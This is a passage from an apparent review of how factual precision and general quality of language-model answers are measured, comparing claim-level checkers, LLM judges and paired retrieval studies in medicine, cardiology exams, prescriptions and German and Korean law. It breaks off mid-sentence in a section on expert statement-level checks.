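### Checking an answer claim by claim

The most direct way to measure factual precision is to check each fact. The procedure for long answers that most later work follows comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. The sentence about the drug contains six: the advice is for adults, it assumes normal kidney function, the dose is 5 mg, the patient takes it once a day, the patient takes it with food, and the treatment lasts two weeks.
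2. Find evidence on each claim in a trusted source.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

The answer with the overdose now scores 5/6, or 0.83, and the correct paraphrase scores 1. ROUGE had put them in the opposite order.

In symbols, the score of an answer *y* is

*f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ I[source C supports a]*

where *A* is the list of claims *a* in the answer, |*A*| is their number, and *I* is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. The score of a model is the average over all prompts that it answers. If it declines to answer, the prompt drops out.

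*OpenFActScore* (2025) explains that checking units smaller than a sentence avoids the subjective label "partly supported". Min and colleagues still had to assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The second assumption is clearly false for drug doses, and the third fails when a corpus contains both the old and the new version of a policy.

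People can do these steps by hand, but a biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average and cost about $4 to check, so Min and colleagues automated them. One language model splits the text into claims, a search finds Wikipedia passages for each claim, and another model receives the claim and passages with the question "True or False?".

Es and colleagues adapted the idea to retrieval systems later in 2023. Their faithfulness score also splits the answer into statements, but it checks them against the passages that the system itself retrieved:

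*F = |V|/|S|*

*S* is the set of statements, and *V* is the set of those that a language model judges to be supported by the passages. Developers don't need gold answers or an outside source to compute the score, so they can use it on any question a user asks. In a test on 50 Wikipedia pages, the score picked the more faithful of two answers in 95% of cases, compared with 72% when ChatGPT graded each answer from 0 to 10. The test was easy because only one of the two answers came from a model that had the page.

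Ru and colleagues added a gold answer to the evaluation with RAGChecker in 2024. The software splits the gold answer and the model's answer into claims. It compares the two sets of claims to measure precision and completeness, and compares the model's claims with the retrieved passages to measure faithfulness.

The differences become clear if the overdose comes from an outdated leaflet in the corpus:

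| | Min and colleagues | Es and colleagues | Ru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claims are checked against | A trusted source | The retrieved passages | The gold answer and, separately, the retrieved passages |
| "50 mg", copied from an old leaflet | Error, if the source is current | Supported | Error for precision, supported for faithfulness |
| A true fact that the gold answer omits | Correct, if the source contains it | Supported, if the passages contain it | Error for precision |

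Ru and colleagues tested eight retrieval systems on ten subjects, including biomedicine and finance. The systems averaged 88–96% faithfulness but only 52–62% precision. The best system, which ran on GPT-4, had a precision of 62%. About 32% of its claims had support in the retrieved passages but not in the gold answer, and only about 6% had support in neither. Some of that 32% must be real errors from misleading passages, but others may be true statements that the gold answer left out, so a precision of 62% doesn't mean that 38% of the claims were false.

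*KnowMT-Bench* has a sensible way to separate these cases. Its checker classifies each claim as supported by the gold answer, contradicted by it or neither, and Chen and colleagues report the share of contradicted claims separately as the false claim rate. A contradicted claim such as "50 mg" lowers precision and raises the false claim rate, while an extra true statement only lowers precision. The false claim rate therefore seems the safer measure of harm for long answers in specialised fields, where gold answers can seldom include everything true.

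### What each step adds in errors

Splitting an answer into claims can lose some claims or their conditions. If "Take 5 mg if your kidney function is normal" becomes "Take 5 mg", a checker may accept the shorter version for a patient it would harm. When Chen and colleagues compared automatic splitting with human annotation on 100 answers, the software missed 5.9% of the claims.

The search for evidence also adds errors. If it misses the right page, a true claim looks unsupported. The source may also be wrong. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. The annotators had made a mistake in three cases, and Wikipedia was inconsistent in one.

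A checker model then gives the verdict. The one Chen and colleagues used, which has 14 billion weights, reached an F1 of 83.6% against human labels. Kumar and colleagues found that a small model trained only to decide whether one text follows from another was about as good as a language model that writes text at finding errors in answers that stay close to their source, but it did little better than chance on summaries that reword the source.

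The score also depends on how irrelevant claims are counted. In Min and colleagues' study, annotators marked about 15% of the claims from PerplexityAI, which uses search, as irrelevant to the question. Its published score of 71.5% counts these as unsupported. Excluding irrelevant claims would raise PerplexityAI's score to about 85% and ChatGPT's to about 65%, widening PerplexityAI's lead from 13 points to 21.

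Mistakes in the verdicts usually make a real improvement look smaller. If *p* is the true precision, *t* is the share of true claims that the checker accepts, and *f* is the share of false claims that it accepts, then

*measured precision = p·t + (1 − p)·f*

If a checker accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and retrieval raises true precision from 0.75 to 0.90, measured precision rises from 0.725 to 0.83. The measured gain is 10.5 points instead of 15 because the checker multiplies every gain by *t* − *f*, the difference between its two acceptance rates, which is 0.7 here.

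This makes it possible to estimate how much a judge loses without the source. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of correct items it doesn't flag. Chance is 0.5, and *t* − *f* equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Three judges with very different prices scored 0.565–0.587 without the source and 0.775–0.795 with it. If a checker with these error rates assessed the claims in the example, a true gain of 15 points would appear as 2–3 points without the source and 8–9 points with it. Paying for a better judge would help much less than adding the source.

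### How an average hides a gain

The rubric described earlier has five equally weighted criteria, each graded from 1 to 5. Retrieval raises the accuracy grade by 0.6, a large gain on that scale, and does not change the other four grades. The overall score rises by only 0.6/5 = 0.12. If the shorter answers also lose 0.6 on completeness, the overall score does not change.

Would a study notice a rise of 0.12? Suppose it has 50 questions and compares the answers to each question with and without retrieval. The differences between the two overall scores vary from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the average difference is 0.8/√50, or 0.113, and the 95% confidence interval is

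*0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.113, or about −0.10 to 0.34*

The interval includes zero, so the paper would probably report "no significant difference" in quality. If the true rise is 0.12, a study of this size would miss it more than four times out of five. A study would need about 350 questions to detect it four times out of five.

The same 50 questions could be enough to detect a gain in accuracy if accuracy is analysed separately instead of averaged with the other four criteria. Grades on one criterion vary more than an average of five, so this example assumes a standard deviation of 1.2. The interval for the accuracy gain is then 0.6 ± 0.33, or 0.27 to 0.93, which is well above zero.

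A ceiling effect can also hide a gain. If the base model already gets the top grade of 5 on 80% of answers and a 4 on the rest, its average is 4.8, and even a perfect system could raise it by only 0.2. Graders who give a 5 to any answer without an obvious flaw will give the same grade to an answer with two subtle errors as to one with none. This is more likely with strong base models, because their fluent answers get high grades even when no one has checked the figures.

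### Why "no difference" does not mean "no change"

The interval from −0.10 to 0.34 is compatible with no change, but also with a rise almost three times as large as the real one. We therefore can't conclude either that quality stayed the same or that it improved.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is an important difference, whereas an ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is none. Researchers set a margin at the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. To conclude equivalence, they must reject both the possibility that the true difference is above the margin and the possibility that it is below the negative of the margin. Testing each at the 5% level gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between those two limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each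 test leaves 5% at one end.

With a margin of ±0.2, the imaginary study comes out as follows for 50 and 400 questions:

| | 50 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Standard error | 0.113 | 0.040 |
| 95% interval | −0.10 to 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Significant difference? | No | Yes |
| 90% interval | −0.07 to 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| Equivalent within ±0.2? | No | Yes |

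With 50 questions the study can show neither a difference nor equivalence, but with 400 it shows both. Both results can hold because the overall score rose, but by less than the amount the researchers had agreed to care about. The interval of −0.41 to +0.21 that Vollmer and colleagues found for their two retrieval systems would also fail this equivalence test.

Even when accuracy is part of the score, a system can pass the equivalence test despite a large change in accuracy. With a margin of ±0.2 on an average of five criteria, one criterion can change by up to a full point if the others stay the same. If retrieval moved accuracy from 3.5 to 4.4, or the reverse, the overall score would change by only 0.18. When the base model already averages 4.8 out of 5, retrieval cannot raise the score by more than the margin, so only a decline could make the two systems differ by more than 0.2.

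To show that retrieval leaves general quality unchanged, researchers should therefore test equivalence on a quality that doesn't depend on facts, such as clarity, and report factual precision alongside it. They must base the equivalence margin on how large a difference readers of the answers would notice or mind, and set it before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find a margin wide enough to show equivalence.

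### When the score rises and the facts get worse

So far the quality scores have mostly understated a gain in factual precision. They can also fall when precision improves or rise when it worsens, and retrieval makes some of these reversals more likely.

Copied wording is one way retrieval can raise a quality score without making an answer more accurate. A base model asked about a company's debt last year might say in its own words that it does not know. With retrieval, it might find a nearly identical statement from the wrong year and copy its sentence, including the wrong amount. Almost every word would then match the gold answer, so the overlap score would jump even though a false answer had replaced a harmless one. The faithfulness score would also be perfect, because the answer matches the retrieved text.

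A confident style can have the same effect on an LLM judge. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists this as a known bias of such judges. Its example is "The answer is definitely X", which may score higher than a more accurate answer that mentions another possibility. A retrieved passage can easily turn a hedged answer into a firm one, whether or not the passage is right. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes three models taking a Polish examination for public procurement adjudicators. The expert committee found serious legal errors in answers that sounded professional, and the automatic grades differed substantially from the committee's.

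Judges may also prefer longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and lengthened them by adding a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. Where this bias remains, it lowers the scores of answers written with retrieval if retrieval makes them shorter, and raises them if the model pads its answers with material from the retrieved passages.

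When a rubric averages five criteria, a few small gains can outweigh a serious loss. If accuracy falls by 0.5, clarity and completeness each rise by 0.6, relevance rises by 0.3, and the fifth criterion doesn't change, the overall score rises by 1.0/5 = 0.2. The summary table would then show the new system as better, even though a doctor would be right to reject it.

Claim-level scores can mislead in a similar way, because they reward leaving things out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that makes only accurate statements but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They therefore recommend publishing the number of claims per answer and the share of questions a model declines to answer.

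The clearest reversal in their paper concerns the checker. They had human scores for biographies by three systems, of which only PerplexityAI used search. They then let ChatGPT check the same claims, first from memory and then with retrieved Wikipedia passages:

| Who checked the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with Wikipedia | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
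| ChatGPT, with Wikipedia passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT checked facts from memory, it ranked PerplexityAI, the only system with search, last, although people had ranked it first. Its accuracy estimate was nearly right for PerplexityAI but far too high for the two systems without search, InstructGPT and ChatGPT itself. A likely explanation is that ChatGPT accepted plausible false statements from itself and the closely related InstructGPT, but lacked details that PerplexityAI had looked up. When ChatGPT was given passages from Wikipedia, its ranking matched the human one.

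## The same model with and without documents, scored against expert answers

Researchers can measure what retrieval changes by asking the same model the same questions with and without retrieved passages. If they compare two different products, any difference may come from the underlying models. Vollmer and colleagues ran this paired comparison on five models with the German oral cancer guideline. In an earlier round of the same study, surgeons graded clarity and completeness as well as accuracy. The results provide much better evidence about factual precision than about general quality.

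### Five models and one guideline

Two surgeons, an oncologist and a medical informatician helped develop 50 questions on 17 areas of the guideline. Twenty-two questions ask for a fact, 17 ask how strongly the guideline recommends something, and the other 11 involve a clinical decision or describe a patient. Each model answered all 50 questions under the same instructions, with and without the five retrieved passages.

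Vollmer and colleagues then deleted all citations and all mentions of the supplied passages, so that these would not reveal which answers used retrieval. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received the question, the gold answer and one response at a time. It graded accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged any answer that contained a hallucination, meaning an invented or contradicted claim.

| | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Difference (95% interval) | Answers with a hallucination |
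|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | +0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | +0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | +0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | +0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | +0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% |
| All five | | | +0.64 (0.47 to 0.80) | 42% → 4% |

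Retrieval narrowed the largest gap between the models' average grades from 0.78 points to 0.14. Mistral Small, which has only 24 billion parameters, scored slightly higher with the guideline than GPT-5 did without it.

The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 are not statistically significant, but their intervals extend to about 0.7 points, so strong models may still gain substantially. They also had less room to improve on a scale that ends at 5. That probably explains only part of their smaller gains, because GPT-5 closed 37% of the distance to the top grade, compared with 59% for Mistral.

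How much a strong model gains also depends on the questions. Vollmer and colleagues added 25 questions taken from the guideline's recommendations. On these, retrieval raised DeepSeek's score from 3.68 to 4.92 and GPT-5's from 4.08 to 4.72, and both gains were significant. The five models gained 1.11 points on average, and the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 32% to 1%. A question built from one recommendation probably has its whole answer in one passage, which is the easiest case for retrieval. In a pilot with 20 questions on another German guideline, about a type of jaw necrosis, the average gain was 1.07 points and hallucinations fell from 40% to 4%.

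For the strong models, the hallucination flags are more informative than the accuracy grades. Without documents, GPT-5 averaged 4.18 for accuracy, close to the grade for "mostly correct with minor errors", yet the judge found a false or invented claim in 28% of its answers. Retrieval reduced this to 4% but raised the accuracy grade by only 0.30, so someone who saw only the grades might conclude that GPT-5 hardly needed the guideline.

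Some of the improvement must come from length, since retrieval shortened the average answer by 45% and a shorter answer has fewer places for a mistake. But if errors had stayed equally frequent per word, the shortening alone would have reduced the share of flagged answers from 42% to roughly 26%, and it fell to 4%. When Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length statistically, the accuracy gain shrank from 0.64 to 0.48 points, and the odds of a hallucination were still 94% lower with retrieval.

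The flag applies to a whole answer, so an answer with one false claim counts the same as one with six. It shows that false claims became much rarer but doesn't measure the factual precision of either version. A larger medical study in which experts checked every statement found losses from retrieval.

In a further test, Vollmer and colleagues skipped the search and gave DeepSeek the correct guideline section directly. Its accuracy rose by 0.88 points to 4.96, and the judge flagged no hallucinations. Ordinary retrieval had raised accuracy by only 0.36 points, even though the search found the right reference for 92% of questions. Finding the right section is evidently not enough if the prompt contains only part of it or mixes it with four other passages.

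### Raters who could tell the answers apart

Three surgeons also graded the paired answers, and the average gain in their scores was 0.61 points, almost the same as the judge's. The surgeons weren't supposed to know which answers used the guideline, but when Vollmer and colleagues asked them to guess, 98.5% of the 1,498 guesses were right, even though the citations had been removed.

A surgeon who recognises the guideline-based answer and expects it to be better may unintentionally grade it higher. This could explain why answers from a custom version of GPT-5 with the guideline averaged 3.80 in the first round of grading but 4.78 when the surgeons graded them again for the paired experiment.

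Deleting citations probably could not have hidden which answers used retrieval. Those answers were about half as long as the others, and a surgeon who knows the guideline will recognise its recommendations. Vollmer and colleagues suspect that experts recognise these answers partly because they are better grounded. If so, blinding is least effective where retrieval most improves the answers, and other studies with expert raters have the same problem whether or not they test for it.

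The judge's grades were within one point of the surgeons' for 95.7% of answers, but this agreement does not show that the judge is unbiased, because the surgeons could recognise the answers. Vollmer and colleagues therefore rely most on two measures that software computed from the search records. The first is the search's recall, which was 92%. The second is how often an answer's citations point to a place in the retrieved passages, which rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model.

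Neither measure shows that answers became more accurate. A model that receives no passages cannot cite a place in them, so the second measure had to start at zero, as Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge. The hallucination flag seems the better evidence for factual precision. The judge has to find a claim that conflicts with the gold answer or with medical knowledge to raise it, so taste has less influence on the flag than on a grade from 1 to 5. A fall from 42% to 4% would be hard to explain by a preference for one style of answer.

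### What happened to clarity

Vollmer and colleagues published clarity and comprehensiveness grades only for the first round, in which the three surgeons compared six systems, and not for the paired answers. Custom GPT ran on GPT-5 and searched the guideline. ConsensusGPT also ran on GPT-5 but used a plug-in that searches scientific literature. The other four systems were open models without documents.

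| | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Clarity | Answers flagged for hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT (guideline) | 3.80 | 4.13 | 4.89 | 7.3% |
| ConsensusGPT (literature) | 3.50 | 4.22 | 4.92 | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.86 | 3.72 | 4.80 | 4.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.63 | 3.68 | 4.82 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.62 | 3.64 | 4.76 | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.54 | 3.56 | 4.76 | 10.0% |

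Custom GPT beat the average of the other five by 0.97 points on accuracy, 0.36 on comprehensiveness and 0.08 on clarity. At first sight, this is the hoped-for effect of retrieval, a large gain in accuracy with almost no change in clarity. The clarity difference is statistically significant (95% interval 0.02 to 0.15) but would count as negligible under a margin of 0.2.

These figures can only suggest such an effect, because the systems ran on different models. GPT-5 may write a little more clearly than the four open models. ConsensusGPT, which used the same model as Custom GPT but without the guideline, scored slightly higher on clarity and comprehensiveness. Its accuracy was 0.30 points lower, but the difference was not significant.

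Every system also averaged at least 4.76 for clarity, which left little room for a gain. The surgeons agreed much less about clarity than about accuracy: correlations between pairs of raters were 0.48–0.62 for clarity and 0.90–0.93 for accuracy. In the first round, they could still see the citations. Custom GPT cited the guideline in 89.3% of its answers, while the other systems cited it or a similar source in at most 25.3%. The surgeons could therefore probably recognise Custom GPT's answers at least as easily as in the later round.

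The surgeons flagged hallucinations in 7.3% of answers from Custom GPT, which used retrieval, a higher rate than for three of the four models without documents. Vollmer and colleagues describe these first-round flags as narrower than the judge's and not directly comparable with them.

The accuracy grades support that. Mistral's average of 2.63 falls between "mostly incorrect" and "partially correct", yet the surgeons flagged only 1.3% of its answers. They must have given most wrong statements low accuracy grades and kept the flag for obvious fabrications. In the later round, the surgeons flagged 16.5% of answers and the judge flagged 18.2% of the same answers, so the surgeons were apparently using a broader standard by then.

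Citations may have added to Custom GPT's count. The first-round definition included invented citations, and a system that names a chapter and a recommendation number in nearly every answer has more chances to get one wrong than a model that names no source. Vollmer and colleagues mention another possibility, that Custom GPT sometimes misread the passages it retrieved.

### Studies in which general quality rose too

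Two small studies of patient information used the same questionnaire, the Quality Analysis of Medical Artificial Intelligence (QAMAI), to grade clarity and accuracy with and without retrieval. The QAMAI also covers relevance, completeness, usefulness and the provision of sources, and each of its six items is graded from 1 to 5.

Moureau, Davis and Hong (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of an Augmented Artificial Intelligence Model for Urogynecology Queries*, uploaded patient leaflets on pelvic floor disorders to a custom version of ChatGPT. Six specialists graded its answers and standard ChatGPT's answers to ten common questions. Pearson, Reyburn and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information*, gave GPT-4o material from two British cancer charities, and seven specialist nurses graded eight pairs of answers.

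| | Moureau and colleagues (medians) | Pearson and colleagues (means) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 → 4 | 3.98 → 4.14 |
| Clarity | 3 → 4 | 4.02 → 4.16 |
| Relevance | 4 → 4 | 4.09 → 4.11 |
| Completeness | 3 → 4 | 3.84 → 3.88 |
| Usefulness | 3 → 4 | 3.80 → 3.96 |
| Sources | 2 → 5 | 1.80 → 3.98 |
| Total out of 30 | 16 → 22 | 21.54 → 24.23 |

The total score rose significantly in both studies. In the cancer study, the sources item accounts for 2.18 of the 2.69 points gained, and none of the other five items changed significantly. The gain on that item follows from the design, because a system without documents mostly can't cite sources, and it need not mean that a patient gets better information. In the urogynecology study, the total rose from 14.5 to 18 even without the sources item, and the specialists preferred the retrieval answer in 81% of comparisons.

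Different baseline scores may explain some of the contrast, since GPT-4o already scored about 4 on most items in the cancer study, while standard ChatGPT had a median of 3 on most items in the urogynecology study. The urogynecology questions also came from topics in the leaflets, so the corpus was sure to cover them. The leaflets were written for patients, so a model that uses their wording may well become both clearer and more accurate.

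Alternatively, the specialists may have recognised the leaflets' wording and graded those answers more generously in every respect. Moureau and colleagues removed the links before the specialists graded the first five items, but did not test whether the specialists could still tell the two systems apart. The paper calls this a minor limitation, but it looks like a major one given the 98.5% in Vollmer and colleagues' test.

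The cancer study comes closer to showing that clarity stays the same, but does not establish it. The nurses' clarity grade rose by 0.14 with retrieval (95% interval −0.01 to 0.30), which is compatible with no change or a modest improvement. An LLM judge that graded all 17 pairs scored clarity 0.12 lower and accuracy 0.76 higher with retrieval. Its accuracy grades deserve little weight because the judge was the same GPT-4o retrieval system that had written half of the answers.

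The nurses found the answers with retrieval no less clear, but a readability formula rated them harder to read. Flesch Reading Ease, which is based on word and sentence length and is higher for easier text, fell from 75.2 to 67.9 with retrieval. The average answer grew from 309 to 371 words. Whether general quality declined therefore depends on which score is used, and no patients graded the answers. Pearson and colleagues also ran one version through a programming interface and the other through the ChatGPT website, so settings other than retrieval may have differed.

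Retrieval shortened answers in Vollmer and colleagues' experiment but lengthened them here, so length seems to depend on the model, the instructions and the documents. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* (2026) reports similar variation between models. Three liver specialists graded answers to 25 questions about drugs that harm the liver. GPT-4o with retrieval averaged 4.58 for both accuracy and conciseness, and without retrieval it had the lowest overall scores in the study. Claude Haiku also used retrieval but was the least concise of the six systems, two of which had no documents.

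A Chinese study found gains on every kind of score. Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues (2025), in *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, gave GPT-3.5 passages from almost 59,000 online conversations in which doctors answered patients' questions about cancer. Three medical professionals graded the results:

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
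|---|---|---|
| Readability | 4.14 | 4.65 |
| Accuracy | 3.85 | 4.76 |
| Authenticity | 4.14 | 4.83 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.128 | 0.148 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.697 | 0.708 |

Accuracy rose most, but readability also rose, by half a point. The text-overlap scores are harder to interpret because the corpus and the gold answers are both doctors' replies from the same dataset, so copied wording alone could have raised those scores.

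The gains were much smaller when Muhetaer and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o on 250 questions from several specialties. The average of the three human grades rose from 4.54 to 4.62 with one form of the question and from 4.53 to 4.66 with another. The paper is not entirely clear about who gave these grades, since it first mentions "simulated physician raters" and then three experienced specialists.

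In the same experiment, GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o on ROUGE-L with the same retrieval (0.095 against 0.140), but the raters graded it slightly higher (4.79 against 4.71).

One of their failures shows that an answer can be readable but inaccurate. A patient asked whether a stone in the lower part of the kidney was serious. The doctor answered that stones under 0.4 cm can pass by themselves, while those over 0.6 cm need shock waves or an endoscopic procedure. The search returned a long advertisement for a shock-wave machine. The model turned it into a fluent answer that mixed medical advice with the advertiser's claims and left out both size limits.

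*A temporally Anchored Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery* (Atri, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains across several scores. Seven specialists graded answers to 105 questions about weight-loss surgery. The full system raised the scores of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from 2.34 to 4.03 on factuality, from 2.11 to 4.43 on relevance and from 2.59 to 4.87 on comprehensiveness.

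It is impossible to tell how much of this is due to retrieval, because the system also checks answers against clinical rules and includes further training on questions from the field. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The average grades imply an overall gain of 2.09 points for this model, but the statistical comparison gives 1.19. Phi-3-mini, which gained the least, improved by 0.65 on factuality but only 0.33 on comprehensiveness.

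These studies suggest that retrieval changes general quality scores as well as accuracy. When the base model was weak, raters usually gave higher grades for clarity or relevance as well as accuracy. With GPT-4o, the changes were often too small to measure reliably. The studies cannot show whether the text actually became clearer, because a rater who notices that an answer is more accurate may also find it better written.

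### Exams and prescriptions

Questions with a fixed answer avoid the problem of raters who recognise the system, although they cannot measure clarity. Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, put 449 multiple-choice questions for heart specialists to 14 models. The corpus consisted of 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents. All 14 models scored higher with retrieval, nine of them significantly. Six of them show the range:

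| | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | 4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | 9.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7% | 78.0% | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | 32.6 |

The weakest models gained most, as in the guideline study, but starting scores do not fully explain the gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started higher than Mistral Large 2 and still gained more than twice as much. Each model rewrote the question before the search, so Claude may have written better queries or made better use of the results.

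Part of Llama's gain came from losing a bias toward option A, not from added medical knowledge. Without documents, the model chose A too often and scored 24.9%, about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options. With retrieval, the bias disappeared. A paired comparison counts the whole improvement as an effect of retrieval, including this part.

Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025), in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, report that retrieval raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 52.15% to 65.57% on a Swedish examination for doctors. They advise caution because they built the benchmark themselves and knew what kind of context would help with its questions. The result shows that the model can use the right information, but not how often a real corpus would contain it.

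The two scores also appear to cover different sets of questions. Moëll and colleagues ran the retrieval test on 488 questions, but the 52.15% score without retrieval doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 488. It does match 279 correct answers out of the full set of 535. If so, the gain on the 488 shared questions could be from about 8 to 18 points, depending on how many of the other 47 the model answered correctly without retrieval.

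Strict marking may also have affected the result. Moëll and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model left out the option label, such as "a)", and this was the most common formatting error across the models they tested. If retrieval made Gemini follow the required format more often, part of the gain came from better formatting rather than more accurate medical answers.

Prescription checks are a harder test, because the model has to work out which facts matter. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 patient cases with 91 prescribing errors, such as a dose that was too high for the patient or two drugs that interact. The models retrieved text from drug monographs and a hospital's own guidelines. Retrieval raised accuracy for four of the five models but lowered it from 51% to 49% for Claude 3.5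 Sonnet, the best of the five.

A difference of two points is about two errors out of 91, so it isn't evidence that retrieval did harm. A ceiling effect can't explain why Claude didn't improve, because it had plenty of room to. Its precision, the share of the problems it reported that were real, also barely changed, from 0.35 without retrieval to 0.34 with it.

Ong and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The retrieved text may have conflicted with what the model had learned in training, the search may have returned irrelevant material, or the task may have required more clinical reasoning than looking up facts can supply. The last seems especially plausible, since a monograph can give a drug's maximum dose but not the reason a particular patient should not have it, given their kidney function and the 12 other medicines they take. The researchers chose Claude without retrieval for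 the next part of the study, in which pharmacists worked with the model.

Dado and colleagues found that average performance on general questions improved even though many individual answers got worse, and the same happened in biomedicine. In *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks*, Joy and Su (2025) tested models on 798 questions about which gene matters most to how a drug treats a disease. Their system retrieved short statements such as "drug X inhibits gene Y" from more than 60 biomedical databases. With retrieval, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 51% to 75.8% and GPT-4o's from 69.8% to 78.6%.

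Joy and Su also report that retrieval corrected 245 wrong answers for GPT-4o mini and 119 for GPT-4o. Compared with the net gains, these counts imply that retrieval also made nearly 50 correct answers wrong for each model, about as many for the stronger model as for the weaker one. On a second set of 842 questions, which asked for a drug that acts on a given biological process, retrieval did not change overall accuracy.

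### Legal opinions

Paired studies outside medicine are less common, and the best recent one found only small gains from retrieval. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) used 81 practice cases from a course that prepares German law students for the state examination. The model receives a description of a dispute and must write a complete legal opinion, which involves identifying the legal questions, finding the provisions that govern them, applying these to the facts and reaching a conclusion. The reference solutions average 7,080 words and cite 52 different provisions, while the case descriptions cite only four.

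Zubaer and colleagues tested seven models with eight methods of retrieving statutes. Three LLM judges scored each legal opinion out of 100 against the reference solution, and the median score counted. The largest gain over the same model without retrieval was 4.1 points, and three models did not improve significantly with any method.

Poor search is part of the reason. Even with 50 retrieved passages, the best method found only 24% of the provisions that the model solutions cite. A description of a dispute over a refused building permit, for example, may not contain the words of the procedural rule that decides it, so a search that matches the description to the statutes will often miss that rule.

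But better search would not have helped much. When Zubaer and colleagues supplied the cited provisions directly, so that the models had 91% of what they needed, scores rose by only 2 to 6 points. By contrast, DeepSeek's accuracy became almost perfect when Vollmer and colleagues gave it the right section of the cancer guideline. This is probably because guideline questions are mostly about what the document recommends, whereas a statute rarely states how a particular dispute should end.

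Models that could recite statutes from memory wrote much better opinions, with a correlation of 0.92 across 32 models. Zubaer and colleagues point out that this does not prove that knowing the statutes causes better opinions. A model that has learned the statutes' wording has probably also seen a lot of legal reasoning that uses it, while retrieval supplies only the wording.

The points are a single overall grade for a very long text, so a gain of 4 points may also understate how much more accurate the individual statements became.

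*Beyond Case Law* measured overlap with expert answers separately from correctness on questions about Korean statutes. ROUGE and BERTScore generally rose when models received legal texts, but higher scores did not always mean more correct answers. The judge accepted only 59% of GPT-4o's answers even when the prompt contained the right statutes, and it preferred GPT-4o's answer to the expert's in fewer than one case in five.

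## Experts check every statement: a large medical study that found losses

Most of the paired medical studies graded whole answers. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had medical experts check each statement in the answers. The answers written with retrieval scored slightly worse on every overall measure.

Kim and colleagues put 200 questions to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, with and without retrieved passages. Half were real questions from patients on an online consultation service. The other half imitated the American medical licensing exam, with a patient's history, symptoms and test results. For each question, the search returned 16 passages from a corpus of 23.9 million PubMed articles, 6.5 million Wikipedia documents, 18 textbooks, the StatPearls articles that doctors use to study for exams, and 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines.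 The system was meant to be typical rather than especially good, so they surveyed 29 earlier papers on medical retrieval and chose the most common search model, MedCPT.

### What the experts scored

The 18 experts were nine doctors in specialist training, who judged the answers, and nine medical students or graduates, who judged the passages and citations. Much of their work relied on "must-have" statements, the facts that a complete answer needs. These came with the dataset for the patient questions, while GPT-4o extracted them from expert-written explanations for the exam questions.

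| Stage | What the experts decided | Judgements | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Does this passage support this must-have statement? | 30,800 | 0.757 |
| Selection | Does this citation come from this retrieved passage? | 26,032 | 0.926 |
| Answer: factuality | Is this statement true? | 15,970 | 0.512 |
| Answer: completeness | Does the answer contain this must-have statement? | 7,700 | 0.742 |

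The total is 80,502 judgements, though fewer than a third concern the answers themselves. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well two experts agree on the same items:

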